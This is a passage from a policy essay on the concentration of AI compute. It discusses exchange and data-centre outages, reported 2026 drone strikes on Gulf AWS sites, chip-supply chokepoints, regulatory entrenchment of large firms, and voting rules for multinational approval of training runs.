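A share bought on one US exchange can be sold on another because the exchanges send their trades to a common clearinghouse, which guarantees that buyers get their shares and sellers their money. CME owns both its exchange and its clearinghouse. Analysts at Bank of America said that a trader who opens a position on CME has to close it there too, so the November outage left traders unable to close their positions. Clearing firms also turned clients away (Clancy, 2025, *Chicago data centre outage forced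 clearers to turn away clients*).

CME stopped trading even though it had a second site, while share trading carried on among exchanges that are all in the same part of New Jersey. In these two cases, having rival exchanges helped more than having a backup site. FMX, a futures exchange that opened in 2024, made the same argument after the outage, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. The analysts thought the outage might help FMX win a rule allowing traders to exchange futures on one market for futures on the other. Without such a rule, a new exchange can't do much for traders whose positions are stuck on the old one.

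Competitors in the same region would not help if a disaster hit the whole region. When the 16 US stock exchanges tested their backup sites in 2020, all of them relied on a single building in Chicago.

### Drones over the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, a data center research body, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud company (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The strikes damaged buildings and power equipment, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Banking and payment services failed (Kahn 2026, Fortune). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

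Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers that are close enough to keep copies of the same data. If one zone has a fire or a power cut, the others take over. The drones took two of the UAE region's three zones offline at once. The short distances that make copying fast also put the copies within reach of the same attack. A copy 1,000 kilometers away would be safer from drones, but each save would take much longer to confirm.

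An April strike hit Amazon's Bahrain operation again, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), and in July Iran claimed to have destroyed it with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

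Many ordinary commercial insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of Gulf war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. They also tested two wars in their model of data center costs:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Extra construction cost, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
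| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of a UAE site compared with a US one | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The insurance assumptions look low beside the quoted price. For a site that cost $4 billion, they amount to $20 million or $40 million a year, whereas 5% of the full cost would be $200 million. Prices quoted at the outbreak of a war may not last, but if they did, the UAE would fall further behind than in the model.

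Building plans have already suffered. OpenAI was to be the first tenant of a planned 5 GW complex in Abu Dhabi and take a fifth of its capacity, but it hadn't signed a lease by mid-September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The war may not be the only reason, since OpenAI also paused a British project over electricity prices, as The Next Web reported. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, called it "misguided" to declare the Gulf's AI ambitions over, but that was in May, before Amazon gave up on some of its customers' data.

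The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying a site would protect it from drones and hide it from the satellites that outside researchers use to measure AI compute, although the site would still have to release its heat.

### What another site would fix

| Event | Would more sites help? | Who would still be in control |
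|---|---|---|
| Cooling failure at a futures exchange | Only if traders could use the other site straight away | The exchange that owns both |
| Attack on cloud data centers in one region | Yes, for customers with copies in another region | The same cloud company |
| Loss of the largest AI data center | Yes, and most already exist | Its owner, for its own models |
| Loss of TSMC's factories in Taiwan | Yes, but new ones take years | TSMC and ASML |
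| A government blocks chip shipments | No | The supplier's government |

AI is less exposed than futures trading to the loss of one building. The Colossus 2 data center holds a little under 3% of the world's AI compute, about as much as the industry adds in two weeks. Losing it would set its owner back much longer, because a replacement site could take a year or two to build. But a developer can keep copies of a model's parameters in several places and restart an interrupted training run from the last saved version.

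The concentration of chip factories is the bigger risk. If a war or earthquake stopped TSMC's production in Taiwan, existing data centers would keep running, but the world's stock of AI compute would almost stop growing. TSMC's factories in Arizona reduce this risk, but not the risk that TSMC will invest too cautiously, as it did in 2023 and 2024, or that the US government will tell it whom to supply.

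### Other uses for a chokepoint

Many critics of compute governance worry that a government able to withhold chips to prevent a dangerous training run could also use that power to win a trade dispute.

Governments already bargain over access to rare earths and chips. China suspended its new limits on rare earths after Xi Jinping met Donald Trump, though the materials were just as dangerous afterward. The UAE lobbied Washington for years before the Trump administration gave it the same access to chips as European countries, according to The Wall Street Journal.

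Some supporters of American leadership in compute want to use it for much more than safety. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that democracies "collectively dominate the AI value chain", in a plan that also includes joint safety research and shared incident reporting. They see keeping the lead as a safety measure, arguing that authoritarian governments with the most compute would use it for repression and military power and would be more likely to hide accidents. But countries outside the coalition have reason to see its safety rules as a rival's terms and to build their own supply chains. Each use of the chokepoint for purposes other than safety gives them more reason to stop depending on it, which leaves less leverage for a real emergency.

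The danger also exists at home, where an official with the power to shut down a data center could threaten a company for political reasons or go easy on a friendly one. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### Would oversight protect the largest firms?

Rules can entrench big companies because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on size. Suppose inspections, security and reporting cost an operator $20 million a year. A typical 1 GW site costs about $8.5 billion a year to run, so the rules would add 0.2% to its costs. They would add 24% for a 10 MW site with the same running cost per megawatt. Licenses could have a similar effect if a regulator preferred to deal with a few familiar firms.

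A high threshold avoids most of this. Only a handful of companies train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and they can afford the paperwork. But regulators have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, which brings in smaller developers. The draft treaty that would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s would affect universities and startups as well as Google.

The hyperscalers' share of AI compute also grew when there was almost no compute regulation to protect them. Oversight can work against the owner of an important site, as it did in the dispute over the pole at Mahwah. But exchange regulation has protected incumbents by making it costly to win approval for batch auctions.

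### Limits on the overseer

Giving the regulator a narrow job could answer these objections. A law could let it require reports and inspections for training runs above a stated size, but forbid it to use those powers for trade policy or to control what models output. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing controls regularly and building in procedural safeguards. Vague wording, like that of the Chip Security Act, would remove much of this protection.

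Courts can enforce a narrow mandate, but slowly. The dispute over the Mahwah links took two years from the first filing to the ruling. If a regulator wrongly kept a new 100 MW data center closed for that long, the owner would lose roughly $1.1 billion at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, even if it eventually won in court. Courts are therefore a better check on general rules than on sudden orders, unless judges can suspend an order while they consider it. Courts are weakest over export controls, because the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the law that companies use to challenge federal agencies.

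Shared control would make it harder for one government to abuse its position, but the voting rule matters. Imagine that three governments must approve a large training run and that each has a 10% chance of refusing a safe one for selfish reasons. If approval has to be unanimous, at least one government will block the run 27% of the time:

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

If two votes are enough, only 3% of safe runs fail:

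3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3 ≈ 3%

Under majority voting, two of the three governments can approve a run that the third has good reason to fear, and a rival like China or the United States is unlikely to accept that. The calculation also assumes that governments decide independently, which allies often don't. Chips that enforce such a vote are still speculative, so for now a government could break the agreement by leaving its own data centers running.
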